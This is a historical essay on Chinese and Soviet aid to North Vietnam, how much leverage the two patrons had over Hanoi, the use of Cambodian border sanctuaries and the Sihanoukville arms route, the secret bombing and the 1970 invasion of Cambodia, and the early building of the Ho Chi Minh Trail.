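China deterred an invasion of North Vietnam and helped arm it, and the Soviet Union supplied the North's missiles, but neither gained much control over how Hanoi fought. In theory, both had plenty of leverage, meaning the power to change what Hanoi did by giving or withholding aid, because Hanoi depended on them for its heavy weapons.

A second patron weakens the first one's leverage. Roughly speaking, a client will do what a patron wants if

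aid the patron withholds − extra aid from its rival > cost to the client of obeying

If China held back 100 lorries and the Soviet Union replaced 80 of them, Hanoi would be only 20 lorries worse off, and China would have lost influence to its rival. A patron that foresaw this might never hold back the lorries. Hanoi also had much to lose by obeying, because its patrons usually wanted to change when it fought and negotiated, and it was fighting to reunite the country.

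By this reasoning, patrons have the most leverage when they agree with each other, as China and the Soviet Union did in 1954.

### Pressure at Geneva

Zhou Enlai began preparing the Viet Minh for a compromise before the Geneva Conference opened. According to *China and the French Indochina War*, he suggested to Ho Chi Minh and Pham Van Dong in late March that they might accept a fixed dividing line in Vietnam. The three men then flew to Moscow, where the Soviet leaders also wanted a negotiated peace.

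Dong still opened with larger demands on 8 May. Besides most of Vietnam, he wanted recognition for communist "resistance forces" in Laos and Cambodia, many of whose members were Vietnamese. Zhou supported him at first, but after talking to the Laotian and Cambodian delegates, he decided that most people in both countries accepted their royal governments.

On 15 June the conference's talks on Korea collapsed, and Zhou feared that those on Indochina would collapse too. He and Molotov told Dong that he would lose the chance of peace unless he admitted that the DRV had troops in Laos and Cambodia. They proposed that all foreign forces leave both countries, and Dong agreed under heavy pressure. The next day Zhou told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that he would persuade the DRV to withdraw its troops.

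Ho accepted a temporary partition of Vietnam in early July, but Dong still seemed reluctant when Zhou returned to Geneva on the 12th. Zhou met him that night and promised that once the French had left, "all of Vietnam will be yours".

Historians who think the Viet Minh leaders had already decided to accept partition point to the news in late June that Ngo Dinh Diem, who had close ties to the United States, would be premier in Saigon. That news cannot explain Dong's concession on Laos and Cambodia, which came earlier and is therefore better evidence of leverage. Zhou argued in these meetings that the Americans would intervene if the talks failed. There is no record of him threatening to cut off supplies, which he hardly needed to do because the Viet Minh had no other patron to turn to.

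Even so, the pressure affected the agreement more than it affected what the DRV did afterwards. The DRV broke the provisions on Laos and Cambodia and ran its supply line through both countries.

### The quarrel over Soviet shipments, 1965

By the early 1960s the Soviet Union and China were enemies, and Khrushchev tried to make Hanoi choose between them. According to the historian Ilya Gaiduk, quoted in *Breaking the Ring of Encirclement* (Khoo 2010), Khrushchev had a "litmus test of loyalty" and would downgrade the relationship if North Vietnam did not side with him against China. Hanoi refused to choose, and when it asked Moscow for military aid in August 1964, after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, it apparently got none.

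The leaders who removed Khrushchev that October dropped the test and offered Hanoi arms without asking it to break with China. In return they wanted small favours, such as a promise not to criticise the Soviet party. Khoo calls this using aid as a wedge, because China would now annoy Hanoi whenever China got in the way of Soviet help.

The only land route from the Soviet Union to North Vietnam ran through China, which gave China many chances to obstruct Soviet aid. The CIA's *The 1965 Sino-Soviet-Vietnamese Controversy over Soviet Military Aid to North Vietnam* (1965) describes the resulting quarrel. In February 1965 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, went to Hanoi prepared to offer MiG fighters and SA-2 missiles. On 25 February Moscow asked China for an "air corridor", meaning standing permission to fly missile equipment and technicians across the country. About thirty transport planes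 flew as far as Irkutsk in Siberia, but China refused the request and they returned home.

Moscow also asked to use one or two air bases near the Vietnamese border, where, by China's account, it would have stationed 500 troops. Their main job was probably to assemble MiGs out of reach of American bombers. China refused that too. It had rejected similar Soviet requests for bases in 1958, and Washington had warned that bases used to defend Hanoi would not be safe from attack.

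The Chinese asked why the Soviet Union did not send everything by sea. Soviet leaders remembered the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when an American naval blockade forced them to choose between a confrontation and a humiliating retreat, and they avoided shipping sensitive weapons to Haiphong throughout 1965. The Chinese taunted them for being afraid. When the Soviets asked to unload military cargo at Canton instead and send it on by rail, the Chinese said the railway was inadequate.

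That left the railway across China from the Soviet border. China wanted Soviet crews to hand over their cargo at the border, and reportedly wanted to deliver it as joint Sino-Soviet aid. The Soviets insisted that their missile crews travel with the equipment. In early March China seems to have stopped a Soviet train.

Khoo dates an agreement on land transport to 30 March. China would let the MiGs through, and Soviet officials accepted that China could inspect the cargo. The CIA believed China had also persuaded Hanoi to refuse Soviet missile crews, which meant waiting for Vietnamese crews to finish training. A Soviet journalist told Italian communists in May that the missile sites would be unusable until winter.

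Aerial photographs fit this account. They showed the first missile site near Hanoi on 5 April. A month later the site was nearly complete but had no missile equipment, and by late June only one of four sites had received any. Meanwhile American bombing was moving north. Around the beginning of June Hanoi changed its mind and apparently persuaded China to let the Soviet crews through. On 24 July those crews probably fired the missiles that brought down the first Phantom.

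The dispute may have deprived Hanoi of about three months of missile cover. Crated MiGs took some three weeks to cross China by rail, and in July builders finished several missile sites in about two weeks. If China had agreed at the end of February, the first missiles could have been ready in April. This is an estimate, and an overloaded Vietnamese railway probably caused some of the delay in June. Much of the CIA's evidence came from foreign communists and diplomats, whom both sides briefed to blame each other, but the photographs of empty launch sites are independent of those accounts.

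The compromise in March is the clearest case of Chinese leverage over Hanoi during the American war. For about two months Hanoi went without missiles that the Soviet Union was willing to send and operate. China achieved this by controlling the railway, without withholding any of its own aid. Hanoi may also have wanted its own men to operate the missiles, because Soviet officers had stopped Castro from firing the ones in Cuba in 1962. China's influence ended when the bombing got worse.

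China refused passage to more anti-aircraft weapons on 26 August and was still holding them up in early November. The CIA concluded that both patrons cared most about their influence in Hanoi and only secondarily about its air defence. The Soviets, for example, had asked China for the air bases knowing that it would refuse and that Hanoi would notice.

### How rivalry raised the bids

Hanoi gained from the same rivalry. In July 1965, a day after the Soviet Union signed an aid agreement with North Vietnam, China granted it one billion yuan. According to Shao and Zhang, China also agreed to draw $20 million and 85 million roubles from its limited reserves so that Hanoi could buy abroad what China could not make. Poor countries rarely give away foreign currency, so this gift is hard to explain unless China was competing with Moscow. Soviet military aid also grew, and by the figures Khoo cites,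 it was at least seven times as large in 1965–68 as in 1960–64.

China's arms deliveries also rose. Khoo, like Shao and Zhang, takes the figures from a history of the Chinese army published in 1989.

| Year | Firearms | Artillery pieces | Shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 80,500 | 1,205 or 1,250 | 335,000 |
| 1965 | 220,767 | 4,439 | 1,800,000 |
| 1966 | 141,531 | 3,362 | 1,066,000 |
| 1967 | 146,600 | 3,984 | 1,363,000 |
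| 1968 | 219,899 | 7,087 | 2,082,000 |
| 1969 | 139,900 | 3,906 | 1,350,000 |
| 1970 | 101,800 | 2,212 | 397,000 |
| 1971–73, yearly average | not given | 9,016 | 2,106,000 |

The two artillery figures for 1964 come from different articles, one of which probably has two digits swapped. The last row is a three-year total of heavy weapons divided by three.

Rivalry was only one reason for the jump in 1965. The United States had just begun bombing the North and sending troops to the South, so Hanoi needed more weapons whoever supplied them. Deliveries then fell in 1966, though the rivalry was as bitter as ever. In May that year Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against his opponents that threw China into chaos. China had promised Hanoi 600 million yuan in economic aid for the year but delivered only 100 million, putting off the rest until 1967.

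China often promised more than it could send. In 1968 it signed a package worth 770 million yuan, but only 50 million was for immediate use. Shao and Zhang suggest that China made such promises partly to encourage Hanoi to follow Chinese advice in the hope of receiving the rest of the money.

### Hanoi opens talks, 1968

Beijing advised Hanoi to keep fighting and not negotiate, but Moscow's advice was nearly the opposite. Gaiduk argues that Soviet leaders feared the war would spread beyond Indochina, so they armed Hanoi while secretly urging it to negotiate.

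On 3 April 1968 Hanoi announced, without consulting the Chinese, that it was willing to talk to the Americans. Ten days later Zhou told Pham Van Dong that the Vietnamese were too "easy to compromise". Mao saw the talks as a sign that Hanoi was moving towards Moscow. The talks suited Moscow, but Hanoi also had its own reasons. It needed to recover from its heavy losses in the Tet offensive, and Johnson had just stopped bombing most of the North.

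Chinese deliveries then fell sharply between 1968 and 1970, with firearms down by more than half, shells by about four-fifths and bullets from 248 million to 29 million. Shao and Zhang think China was showing its displeasure, and the timing supports this explanation. But China had other reasons to send less. The Cultural Revolution was still hurting its economy, and after the border fighting of March 1969 it feared a Soviet attack and needed weapons at home. Hanoi may also have asked for less once the Tet fighting died down.

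If the cuts were a punishment, they failed to stop Hanoi from negotiating. It met secretly with the Americans in Paris in September 1968 and went on talking. By then most of its military aid came from the Soviet Union, so China had less power to hurt Hanoi than in 1954. In September 1970 Mao gave way. He praised Hanoi's diplomacy to Dong and said that China "must give" the Vietnamese what they wanted.

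### The price of Nixon's visits

Mao had come to see the Soviet Union as the greater danger and wanted better relations with the United States, which was still at war with his ally. This made Hanoi suspicious, and China promised it much more aid in response. Chinese pledges, including foreign currency, rose from 508 million yuan in 1970 to 1,746 million in 1971 and 2,231 million in 1972. The totals for 1971 and 1972 match the sum of each year's agreements. This time China also delivered a great deal. Between 1971 and 1973 it sent an average of about four times as many artillery pieces a year as in 1970, along with nearly 14,000 lorries and 420 tanks over the three years. Some of these came from the Chinese army's own stocks because the factories could not keep up.

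This rise began in October 1970, when China signed the first big package, for 1971. That was nine months before Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger first went to Beijing, so Nixon's visit cannot explain the start of the rise. The scholar Kosal Path, whom Shao and Zhang cite, attributes the renewed aid mainly to the American escalation in Indochina in 1970. The visit better explains the next increase. Hanoi asked China to cancel the invitation, and China refused. Then, on 27 September 1971, between Kissinger's two trips, China promised 1.8 billion yuan for 1972, one and a half times what it had promised the previous October.

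Hanoi accepted Chinese aid but did not trust Beijing. In *Hanoi's War*, the historian Lien-Hang Nguyen writes that North Vietnam's leaders saw the new aid agreements as "palliatives for détente and rapprochement". They were also angry with Moscow because Brezhnev was due to receive Nixon in May 1972.

North Vietnam began its 1972 offensive on 30 March, between Nixon's summits in Beijing and Moscow, with more than 200 Soviet-made tanks in the lead. Its leaders hoped to force a settlement on their own terms before the great powers could arrange one for them. An attack with Soviet weapons was bound to complicate Soviet diplomacy, but Brezhnev still received Nixon on schedule. Hanoi fought on without the agreement of either patron, though both wanted better relations with Washington.

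The Chinese also advised Hanoi to be flexible about the South Vietnamese president, Nguyen Van Thieu, so that the Americans could accept a peace. Hanoi's negotiators insisted that he resign but eventually dropped the demand, and his government was one of the four parties that signed the peace agreement in January 1973. Hanoi had other reasons to let Thieu stay for a while. It had lost about 100,000 troops in the offensive, and it had learned that Washington might tolerate Saigon's fall if it came a decent interval after the Americans left. Either would have been enough without China's advice.

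### Did aid change Hanoi's decisions?

Shao and Zhang conclude that "no evidence exists" that Chinese aid influenced Hanoi's decisions or its conduct of the war. This seems right for the main decisions after 1965. Hanoi opened talks in 1968 against China's wishes, attacked in 1972 between Nixon's summits in Beijing and Moscow, and ignored Chinese advice again after the peace agreement. Lien-Hang Nguyen, who examines the Vietnamese side, similarly argues that Le Duan, not Ho or Giap, ran the war, and that he outmanoeuvred China and the Soviet Union as well as his rivals at home.

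The claim is too strong if it covers everything. China apparently did change Hanoi's mind in 1965 about who would operate the missiles, if only for two months. At Geneva, China and the Soviet Union together got Dong to make a concession he did not want to make, though that was ten years before the period Shao and Zhang study.

Shao and Zhang could also have missed some kinds of influence because they worked mainly from Chinese documents, which record what Beijing gave and what its leaders said. A client that expects its patron to cut aid may give way before anyone makes a threat, and the evidence of that would be in Hanoi. Citing Nguyen, Shao and Zhang say that by late 1972 Vietnamese leaders knew they could not count on unconditional support while they remained stubborn in Paris. That fear may have helped persuade them to sign, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the American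 bombing that December.

### What the bargain cost

After the peace agreement, China wanted calm in Indochina more than a united Vietnam. Its leaders advised Hanoi to rest and rebuild while South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia stayed neutral for five to ten years. Hanoi promised not to hurry. It asked for 8.1 billion yuan in aid for 1974, and China agreed to 2.5 billion.

In July 1973 China also tried to deal separately with the southern communists' Provisional Revolutionary Government by sending it supplies without going through Hanoi. This would have given China a client of its own in the South. Hanoi protested, and China went back to sending everything through the North.

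PAVN units began probing attacks on South Vietnamese positions in the summer of 1974. In August Zhou, who was dying, told a Vietnamese visitor that nearly half of all China's foreign aid had gone to North Vietnam and that it was time to stop. Chinese shell deliveries in 1975 were 43 per cent of their 1973 level. Hanoi took Saigon that April despite the cuts.

Once the war was won, China no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union in giving aid. In August 1975 it turned down Hanoi's request for more, saying that the defeated South Vietnamese army had left plenty of weapons behind. In September it offered a loan of 100 million yuan, with repayments starting in 1986. Shao and Zhang found no sign of a new aid agreement after that.

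Vietnam and China quarrelled over their border and over Hanoi's treatment of its ethnic Chinese residents. The alliance collapsed in 1978, and Chinese troops invaded Vietnam in 1979. Shao and Zhang call the aid to Hanoi arguably China's biggest foreign policy failure of the Cold War, because China spent so much on it and ended up with an enemy.

Vietnam's war with China was a delayed result of accepting help from both sides. Khoo argues that Hanoi gained most from the Sino-Soviet split while the Americans were fighting, but that each step towards Moscow damaged its alliance with Beijing. He thinks this mattered more than any dispute between China and Vietnam. Other historians give more weight to causes such as Mao's wish to keep China in a state of revolution. Khoo's explanation has the advantage of fitting later events, since the conflict between China and Vietnam eased when China and the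 Soviet Union began to settle their quarrel in the mid-1980s.

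## Sanctuary and the Cambodian border areas

China and the Soviet Union sent Hanoi weapons, but communist troops in the South also needed somewhere to store them and to rest between battles. Many did both in Cambodia, just across the border from the fighting.

A sanctuary is a place where a force is safe and from which it can fight. A general in exile on another continent is safe, but he cannot send a battalion into battle from there and bring it back to recover. The enemy may stay out of a sanctuary because it cannot attack or chooses not to.

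An enemy may leave a sanctuary alone because it lacks the means to reach it or to find targets there. The French, for example, had too few aircraft to bomb southern China. Sometimes an enemy could attack but expects to lose more than it would gain. That restraint can end as soon as a president changes his mind, whereas an enemy that lacks the means usually needs years to get new aircraft, bases or informants.

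The Americans could reach any part of Indochina, so sanctuaries there existed mostly because they chose to limit their attacks. Some were safer than others, because the Americans often bombed places they would not invade.

| Territory | American ground attack | American air attack | What held the Americans back |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None | No bombing campaign | Fear of war with China |
| North Vietnam | No invasion | Heavy, with limits and long pauses | Mainly fear of Chinese intervention |
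| Laos | No invasion | Heavy | A long-standing policy against invading |
| Cambodia to March 1969 | No invasion | No bombing campaign | Hope of keeping Cambodia neutral |
| Cambodia, March 1969 to April 1970 | No invasion | Secret bombing near the border | Fear of protest at home and abroad |
| Cambodia, May and June 1970 | Up to 30 kilometres inside | Open bombing | Limits that Nixon set |
| Cambodia from July 1970 | None | Open bombing over a growing area | Protest at home, then an act of Congress |

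Unlike China, Cambodia had an army too small and badly equipped to fight back if the Americans attacked, so it was safe only while American leaders thought its neutrality worth preserving.

### Sihanouk's bargain

Prince Norodom Sihanouk had led Cambodia since the 1940s, first as king and then as head of state. The CIA historian Ahern (2004) writes in *Good Questions, Wrong Answers* that Sihanouk expected China to dominate the region permanently, and that in 1962 he predicted Cambodia would one day become a communist "People's Republic". In the meantime, he tried to keep Cambodia independent by making concessions to both sides.

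Sihanouk also blamed Washington for not stopping Thailand and South Vietnam, both American allies, from supporting Cambodian dissidents. When South Vietnamese officers overthrew and killed Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963, he apparently suspected that the Americans were involved and might do the same to him. He cancelled American aid that month and broke off diplomatic relations in May 1965.

A CIA informant later said that Sihanouk, on a visit to Beijing in November 1965, had agreed in principle to let Chinese arms cross Cambodia. By this account, Sihanouk and Zhou Enlai settled on 20,000 tons the following summer. In July 1966 the Central Office for South Vietnam, the communist headquarters that directed the southern war, set up a transport unit in Cambodia disguised as a trucking firm called Hak Ly.

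The first Chinese ship carrying arms reached Sihanoukville, Cambodia's new deep-water port, in December 1966. Cambodian soldiers supervised the unloading and took the cargo to an army depot at Kompong Speu, on the way to the capital, Phnom Penh. Lorries then carried it to communist camps along the border. The Cambodian army kept up to a tenth of some shipments.

According to a 1995 Vietnamese history that Ahern cites, Hanoi moved 21,400 tons through the port and paid Cambodia more than $50 million in port fees and transport charges. That is over $2,300 a ton. Some of the money may have come from the foreign currency China was giving Hanoi, though this is a guess.

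Sihanouk also hoped that the Vietnamese would stay near the border and leave the rest of his country alone. He publicly denied that they were there, but in November 1967 an informant reported that he had privately admitted allowing the arms traffic despite the risk of American reprisals. Around the same time, Washington gave him intelligence about the communist camps to see how he would respond. He complained in the press about the Viet Cong and asked for an international investigation, then withdrew the request.

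The Americans identified the communist camps by number. Base Areas 352 and 353 were in the Fishhook, a bend in the border north-west of Saigon, and 367 and 706 were in the Parrot's Beak, a wedge of Cambodia that points towards the city. The camps held stores, bunkers and resting troops, and Nalty writes that the Vietnamese kept Cambodian officials, soldiers and civilians out of them.

### How much came through Sihanoukville

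American intelligence officers argued for years about whether Sihanoukville mattered. Analysts at the military command in Saigon (MACV) thought most arms for the southern half of South Vietnam came through the port, while the CIA thought most came overland through Laos. Mobley (2024), in *Cambodia’s Role in Shipping Arms to Communist Forces in South Vietnam, 1966–70*, notes that the answer could have influenced decisions to widen the war into Cambodia or to stop bombing Laos.

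At first the CIA judged that the arms landing at Sihanoukville roughly matched the needs of Cambodia's own army. It estimated that communist forces in the two southernmost of South Vietnam's four military zones needed less than seven tons of arms and ammunition a day. At the end of 1968 the CIA (1968) accepted that Cambodian officers were helping to move arms, but it still disagreed with MACV about how much was reaching Vietnam, how much the Cambodians were keeping, and how far the communists had lost the use of other routes.

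| Estimate | Tons of arms and ammunition through Sihanoukville |
|---|---|
| CIA, late 1968 | 1,600–1,700 at least, perhaps 7,000–8,000 |
| MACV, late 1968 | More than 13,000 |
| CIA, mid-1970 | 7,100 |
| MACV, mid-1970 | 17,800 |
| CIA, December 1970, from Cambodian records | Just over 21,000 |
| Vietnamese history, 1995 | 21,400 |

The estimates from 1968 cover only the first 21 months of the traffic. The Vietnamese figure may include some supplies other than arms.

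Cambodian officers settled the argument after they overthrew Sihanouk in March 1970. Lieutenant Colonel Les Kosem, who had helped run the traffic, let the CIA copy his files, and Mobley reports that the agency received more than 12,000 pages. The files showed that Chinese ships had delivered 21,600 tons of military supplies between December 1966 and April 1969, almost all of it arms and ammunition. The CIA's estimate had been about a third of the true figure and MACV's about 85 per cent.

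The Vietnamese figure is persuasive support, because Hanoi had its own records and no obvious reason to match the CIA's total.

The CIA had good reason to be sceptical at first. According to Ahern, informants were reporting arms shipments two years before there were any. But the agency's analysts went on doubting after better informants appeared. They assumed that Hanoi would not depend on a port that Sihanouk could close. Ahern thinks this was plainly wrong, because Hanoi could use the port while it was open and go back to the overland route if it closed.

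The analysts also applied a double standard. They rejected reports about the port because the details conflicted, but accepted the overland theory with almost no reports of arms moving overland into the far south. When the evidence conflicted, they relied on a colleague's estimate of how fast dockers could unload a ship, which turned out to be much too low. Some may have disliked the conclusion the evidence pointed to. One member of a team that visited Saigon in late 1968 thought that American generals wanted to attack Cambodia out of frustration, and saw his job as defending the overland theory.

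MACV's estimates were more accurate, although its evidence was no better. A senior CIA official recalled that MACV's analysts were embarrassed to admit they were using "shoddy, low-grade reports". They had sometimes counted grain shipments as arms.

The Cambodian records trace about 18,000 tons to the border camps, or roughly 20 tons a day over 29 months. That is about three times what the CIA thought the two southern zones needed. Some of the arms went to communist forces further north, which explains part of the gap. For the rest, either the fighting used more ammunition than the CIA believed or the communists were building up large stocks.

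The records also show only about 850 tons entering Cambodia from Laos, less than 4 per cent of the total. This is probably too low, because Cambodian officers recorded the traffic they helped with and might never have heard about loads that Vietnamese porters carried through the forest.

### The secret bombing

The day after he took office in January 1969, Nixon asked for a study of how to cut off supplies to the communists in Cambodia. The American commander in Vietnam, General Creighton Abrams, suggested bombing the Central Office for South Vietnam with B-52s. He believed it was in the Fishhook. In late February communist gunners fired rockets into Saigon. Nixon approved the raid, then postponed it to consult his advisers. After more rockets hit Saigon on 14 March, he ordered the raid to go ahead.

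Bombing Cambodia was partly a substitute for bombing North Vietnam. Abrams had also proposed air strikes on the North, but Nixon's civilian advisers ruled them out. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, later wrote that none of them could face the public outcry that renewed bombing there would cause. Bombing Cambodia looked less politically risky, as long as the public did not find out.

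Nixon therefore had the military falsify its records. According to Nalty, Abrams sent two requests for every raid, an ordinary one naming a target in South Vietnam near the border and a secret one naming the real target in Cambodia. The bombers flew towards the false target and then crossed the border. Only the pilot and navigator of each plane knew for certain that it had crossed. The ground radar operators who told them when to drop their bombs destroyed their calculations and reported a strike on South Vietnam.

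On 18 March, 59 B-52s flew to the Fishhook for the first raid. Over the next fourteen months, B-52s flew 3,875 sorties and dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs on six base areas. Planners named the areas after meals and called the campaign Operation Menu. The bombs weighed nearly five times as much as all the arms that had come through Sihanoukville.

That spring, two American journalists reported the bombing or plans for it, but nobody pursued the story. Congress as a whole did not learn how the Air Force had hidden the raids until 1973, when a former officer, Major Hal Knight, told a Senate committee that he had destroyed the records at his radar site.

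Sihanouk did not protest the bombing. Since early 1968 he had seemed to hint to the Americans that he would tolerate raids on the Vietnamese camps if they were secret and killed no Cambodians. He may have hoped the raids would weaken Hanoi's hold on the border. In July 1969, with the raids in their fourth month, Cambodia and the United States restored diplomatic relations.

The military results are hard to judge because trees and cloud hid the damage. Abrams believed the raids had made the communists scatter their supplies and spend time and labour on stronger bunkers. The raids did not prevent a communist offensive in May 1969, though it was weak. American and South Vietnamese soldiers who entered the base areas a year later still found them full of supplies.

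### The coup and the invasion

Sihanouk's bargain with Hanoi was hurting Cambodia's economy because Vietnamese troops were taking much of the rice that the country would otherwise have exported. In the spring of 1969 the Cambodians stopped arms moving from the port and the depot to the border. Nalty attributes this to Sihanouk, while an informant cited by Ahern attributes it to General Lon Nol, a leading anticommunist who soon became prime minister. While in Hanoi for Ho Chi Minh's funeral that September, Sihanouk apparently received a promise that the Vietnamese would not expand beyond their border camps, and arms deliveries later resumed.

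While Sihanouk was abroad in March 1970, his opponents ordered the Vietnamese to leave the country. On 18 March they deposed him, and Lon Nol took charge. The new government immediately stopped the arms traffic through Sihanoukville. The Vietnamese ignored the order to leave, and Cambodian officers began asking South Vietnamese commanders across the border for help.

Lon Nol's army was too weak to stop the Vietnamese communists, who attacked its outposts in the east during April and were reported to be within 32 kilometres of Phnom Penh. Nixon had asked for invasion plans by 26 March and at first preferred to use only South Vietnamese troops. His secretaries of state and defence opposed sending American troops because they expected protests at home. Nixon overruled them when the South Vietnamese hesitated to attack the Fishhook.

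South Vietnamese troops entered the Parrot's Beak on 29 April. On 1 May the American 1st Cavalry Division and South Vietnam's airborne division attacked the Fishhook after a night of B-52 raids. In two hours, 87 helicopters landed a whole American brigade, which had twelve men wounded and none killed that day. Aircraft flew 1,129 tactical missions in the first eight days of the invasion.

The two armies launched eleven major operations, the last of which ended on 22 July. Nixon barred American ground troops from going more than 30 kilometres into Cambodia and withdrew them by the end of June, as he had promised. South Vietnamese troops could go further and stay longer.

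Nixon had told the public that the troops would attack the communist headquarters for all of South Vietnam, but they never found it. A captured clerk said that the headquarters had received 24 hours' warning of B-52 raids and had moved three times to escape approaching soldiers. Even without American restraint, it had some protection because the Americans could not locate it.

They did find a great many weapons. The table compares what they and the South Vietnamese captured with what the Cambodian records list as coming by sea.

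| | Delivered through Sihanoukville | Captured in 1970 | Captured as a share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 238,000 | 25,000 | About 11% |
| Rounds of ammunition | 184 million | At least 15 million | About 8% |

The communists had already sent many of the delivered weapons into South Vietnam and fired much of the ammunition, so the invaders must have captured a larger share of what was still in storage than of the total delivered. Some of the captured arms may also have come through Laos.

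Nalty's figure for captured food, almost 80 tons, is hard to believe, because that much would have fed 40,000 soldiers for less than three days at 0.7 kilograms per soldier per day. It probably leaves out most of the rice.

Five American airmen died, two were wounded and one was missing. Nalty says these eight equalled about half of one per cent of the US Army's casualties in the period, which implies that some 1,600 soldiers were killed, wounded or missing. The South Vietnamese, who supplied much of the invading force, also took losses.

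### Did the invasion succeed?

Sir Robert Thompson, a British expert on guerrilla war who had served in Malaya, called the military effects "little short of spectacular". He thought the communists would pose almost no threat to the southern half of South Vietnam for at least a year. They had lost their stores and the port, and had to use men and supplies to extend the route through Laos and fight Lon Nol. Ahern notes that Hanoi sent everything overland to prepare for its next great offensive, which did not begin until March 1972. Meanwhile, Nixon continued to withdraw American troops.

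The invasion was only partly responsible for this. Hanoi's most lasting loss was the port, which Lon Nol had closed six weeks before any American division crossed the border. The invasion may have helped keep it closed, since a communist army in Phnom Penh would have reopened it. Hanoi could replace the captured weapons, though moving new ones through Laos took longer than unloading them from a ship.

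The communists also moved west, and by late June they had surrounded Cambodian troops and their families in two north-eastern towns, Ba Kev and Labansiek. American transport planes had to fly out about 7,000 people, and the Cambodian army then abandoned the north-east. This gave Hanoi, which had lost the use of its border camps for two months, a much larger area in which to build new ones.

American bombing followed them. On 30 May aircraft began attacking roads and rivers in north-eastern Cambodia, and during the summer Abrams won permission to bomb a larger area. American planes also supported Lon Nol's soldiers in battle, although officially they were only cutting supply lines that threatened American troops in Vietnam. Of the 8,000 or so missions reported as inside the bombing zone by February 1971, some 3,600 had hit targets outside it.

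The British journalist William Shawcross blamed the Nixon administration for the war, famine and mass killing that followed in Cambodia and lasted for more than a decade. He accepted that North Vietnamese troops had controlled the border areas but argued that Nixon had alternatives to invasion. Nalty thinks Shawcross's account leaves out too much, including Sihanouk's misjudgements, Lon Nol's ambition and the ruthlessness of the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists.

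The order of events supports Nalty on how the fighting started. The Vietnamese were attacking Lon Nol's outposts before the invasion, after he had tried to expel them. But Shawcross is more convincing about the invasion's effects. It drove a large army out of its camps towards the interior of a country that could not defend itself, and American ground troops then left. The operation probably served Nixon's stated purpose, protecting the withdrawal from Vietnam, for a year or more, but Cambodians suffered most of the harm.

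### Why American restraint ended

Communist troops had used the border areas for years before the Americans bombed them. In 1969, American leaders came to expect more gain and less political risk from attacking. As the American army in Vietnam shrank, enemy troops resting across the border became more dangerous to the soldiers who remained. Sihanouk's apparent consent and the falsified bombing records reduced the political risk. The coup then replaced Sihanouk, who had tolerated the Vietnamese troops, with a ruler who wanted them out.

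Hanoi could do little about any of this. Unlike China, it could not threaten the United States with a wider war. It had also never admitted that it had troops in Cambodia, so it could not denounce the bombing without revealing their presence, which made it easier for the Americans to keep the raids secret. Hanoi made no propaganda from the raids and, by Kissinger's account, never raised them in the peace talks.

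The American government could not hide the invasion, and the reaction to it restored some of the earlier restraint. On 4 May National Guardsmen fired into a protest at Kent State University in Ohio and killed four students. Between 75,000 and 100,000 people demonstrated in Washington five days later. In December Congress barred American ground troops and military advisers from entering Cambodia or Laos, though it did not ban bombing. This law left communist forces there safer from American infantry than they had been before the invasion, because a president could no longer send troops in on his own decision.

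The Cambodian port was a cheaper and easier way to supply the far south, but Hanoi kept the land route through Laos open the whole time, so its war did not depend on Sihanouk's goodwill. When the Cambodians closed the port, Hanoi could move its supplies back to the land route, which its own troops controlled.

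## The building of the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Hanoi's soldiers had been building the Ho Chi Minh Trail for eleven years by the time Cambodia closed its port in 1970. The Vietnamese called it the Truong Son route, after the mountains between Vietnam and Laos.

### Group 559 and the first porters

In 1959 the Vietnamese party leaders decided to support a war in the South, and in May they set up an army unit to move people and weapons there, called Group 559 after the month and year. Later that year they created Group 759 to carry supplies by sea and Group 959 to arm and advise the Pathet Lao. Hanyok's *Spartans in Darkness* (2002), a history written for the US National Security Agency, stresses that Hanoi decided to treat Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia as a single battlefield, which its enemies did not do until very late in the war.

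The first route crossed the Demilitarized Zone and followed a road past Khe Sanh to the A Shau Valley, avoiding Laos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005), the first porters used it on 10 June 1959, each carrying either four rifles or a 20-kilogram box of ammunition. The largest parties the Americans knew of that year had about thirty people. Thirty porters could bring 120 rifles or 600 kilograms of ammunition, and the ammunition would weigh about a fifth of one truck's load in later years.

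Hanoi wanted to hide its part in the war. In the first three years, nearly everyone it sent south was a southerner who had moved north after 1954. Before they left, Hanoi took away their northern clothes, papers, letters and photographs. In 1960 a plantation owner found a bundle of rifles that porters had left behind. Early in 1961 Group 559 began moving the route across the mountains into Laos.

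### The neutrality of Laos

Laos had about three million people, and its government in Vientiane had little control over the mountains. In August 1960 a paratroop captain, Kong Le, seized the capital. When a right-wing general drove him out, he joined forces with the Pathet Lao. Soviet aircraft supplied them, and PAVN battalions fought beside them. By May 1961 they held much of eastern Laos, including the land next to North and South Vietnam. American planners considered sending 60,000 to 140,000 troops, but President Kennedy did not want to fight there, and the army's chief of staff doubted that he could supply a force in such terrain.

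On 23 July 1962 fourteen countries, including the United States and North Vietnam, signed a declaration that made Laos neutral and required foreign troops to leave. The Americans withdrew their soldiers but kept secretly supplying an army of about 14,000 Hmong, a highland people, to fight the Pathet Lao. North Vietnam left about 6,000 troops in place.

The agreement restricted the United States more than North Vietnam, which used Laos while denying it. Van Staaveren's *Interdiction in Southern Laos, 1960-1968* (1993) explains that Laos could not join a foreign military alliance, so the Americans could not open a headquarters or bases there. They had to fly from Thailand and South Vietnam, and their ambassador in Vientiane obtained the Laotian government's approval for operations.

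But the PAVN and the Pathet Lao already held that part of Laos, so the agreement did not give Hanoi its route. Even without the agreement, the Americans would have needed a large army to cut it, in mountains with few roads, and Kennedy had already decided not to send one.

### From paths to roads

Group 559 soon added bicycles, preferably French or Czech ones. With wider handlebars, extra suspension and a pallet, a bicycle could carry 180 kilograms or more, as much as nine porters. A truck carried about three tons, as much as 150 porters.

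At first the sea route was more important than the Trail. Hanyok cites an estimate that in 1965 the communists received nearly 70 per cent of their supplies by sea. American and South Vietnamese patrols then made the voyages so dangerous that Hanoi suspended them from mid-1968 until the end of 1969. The Trail had to carry more, although some supplies went through Sihanoukville instead.

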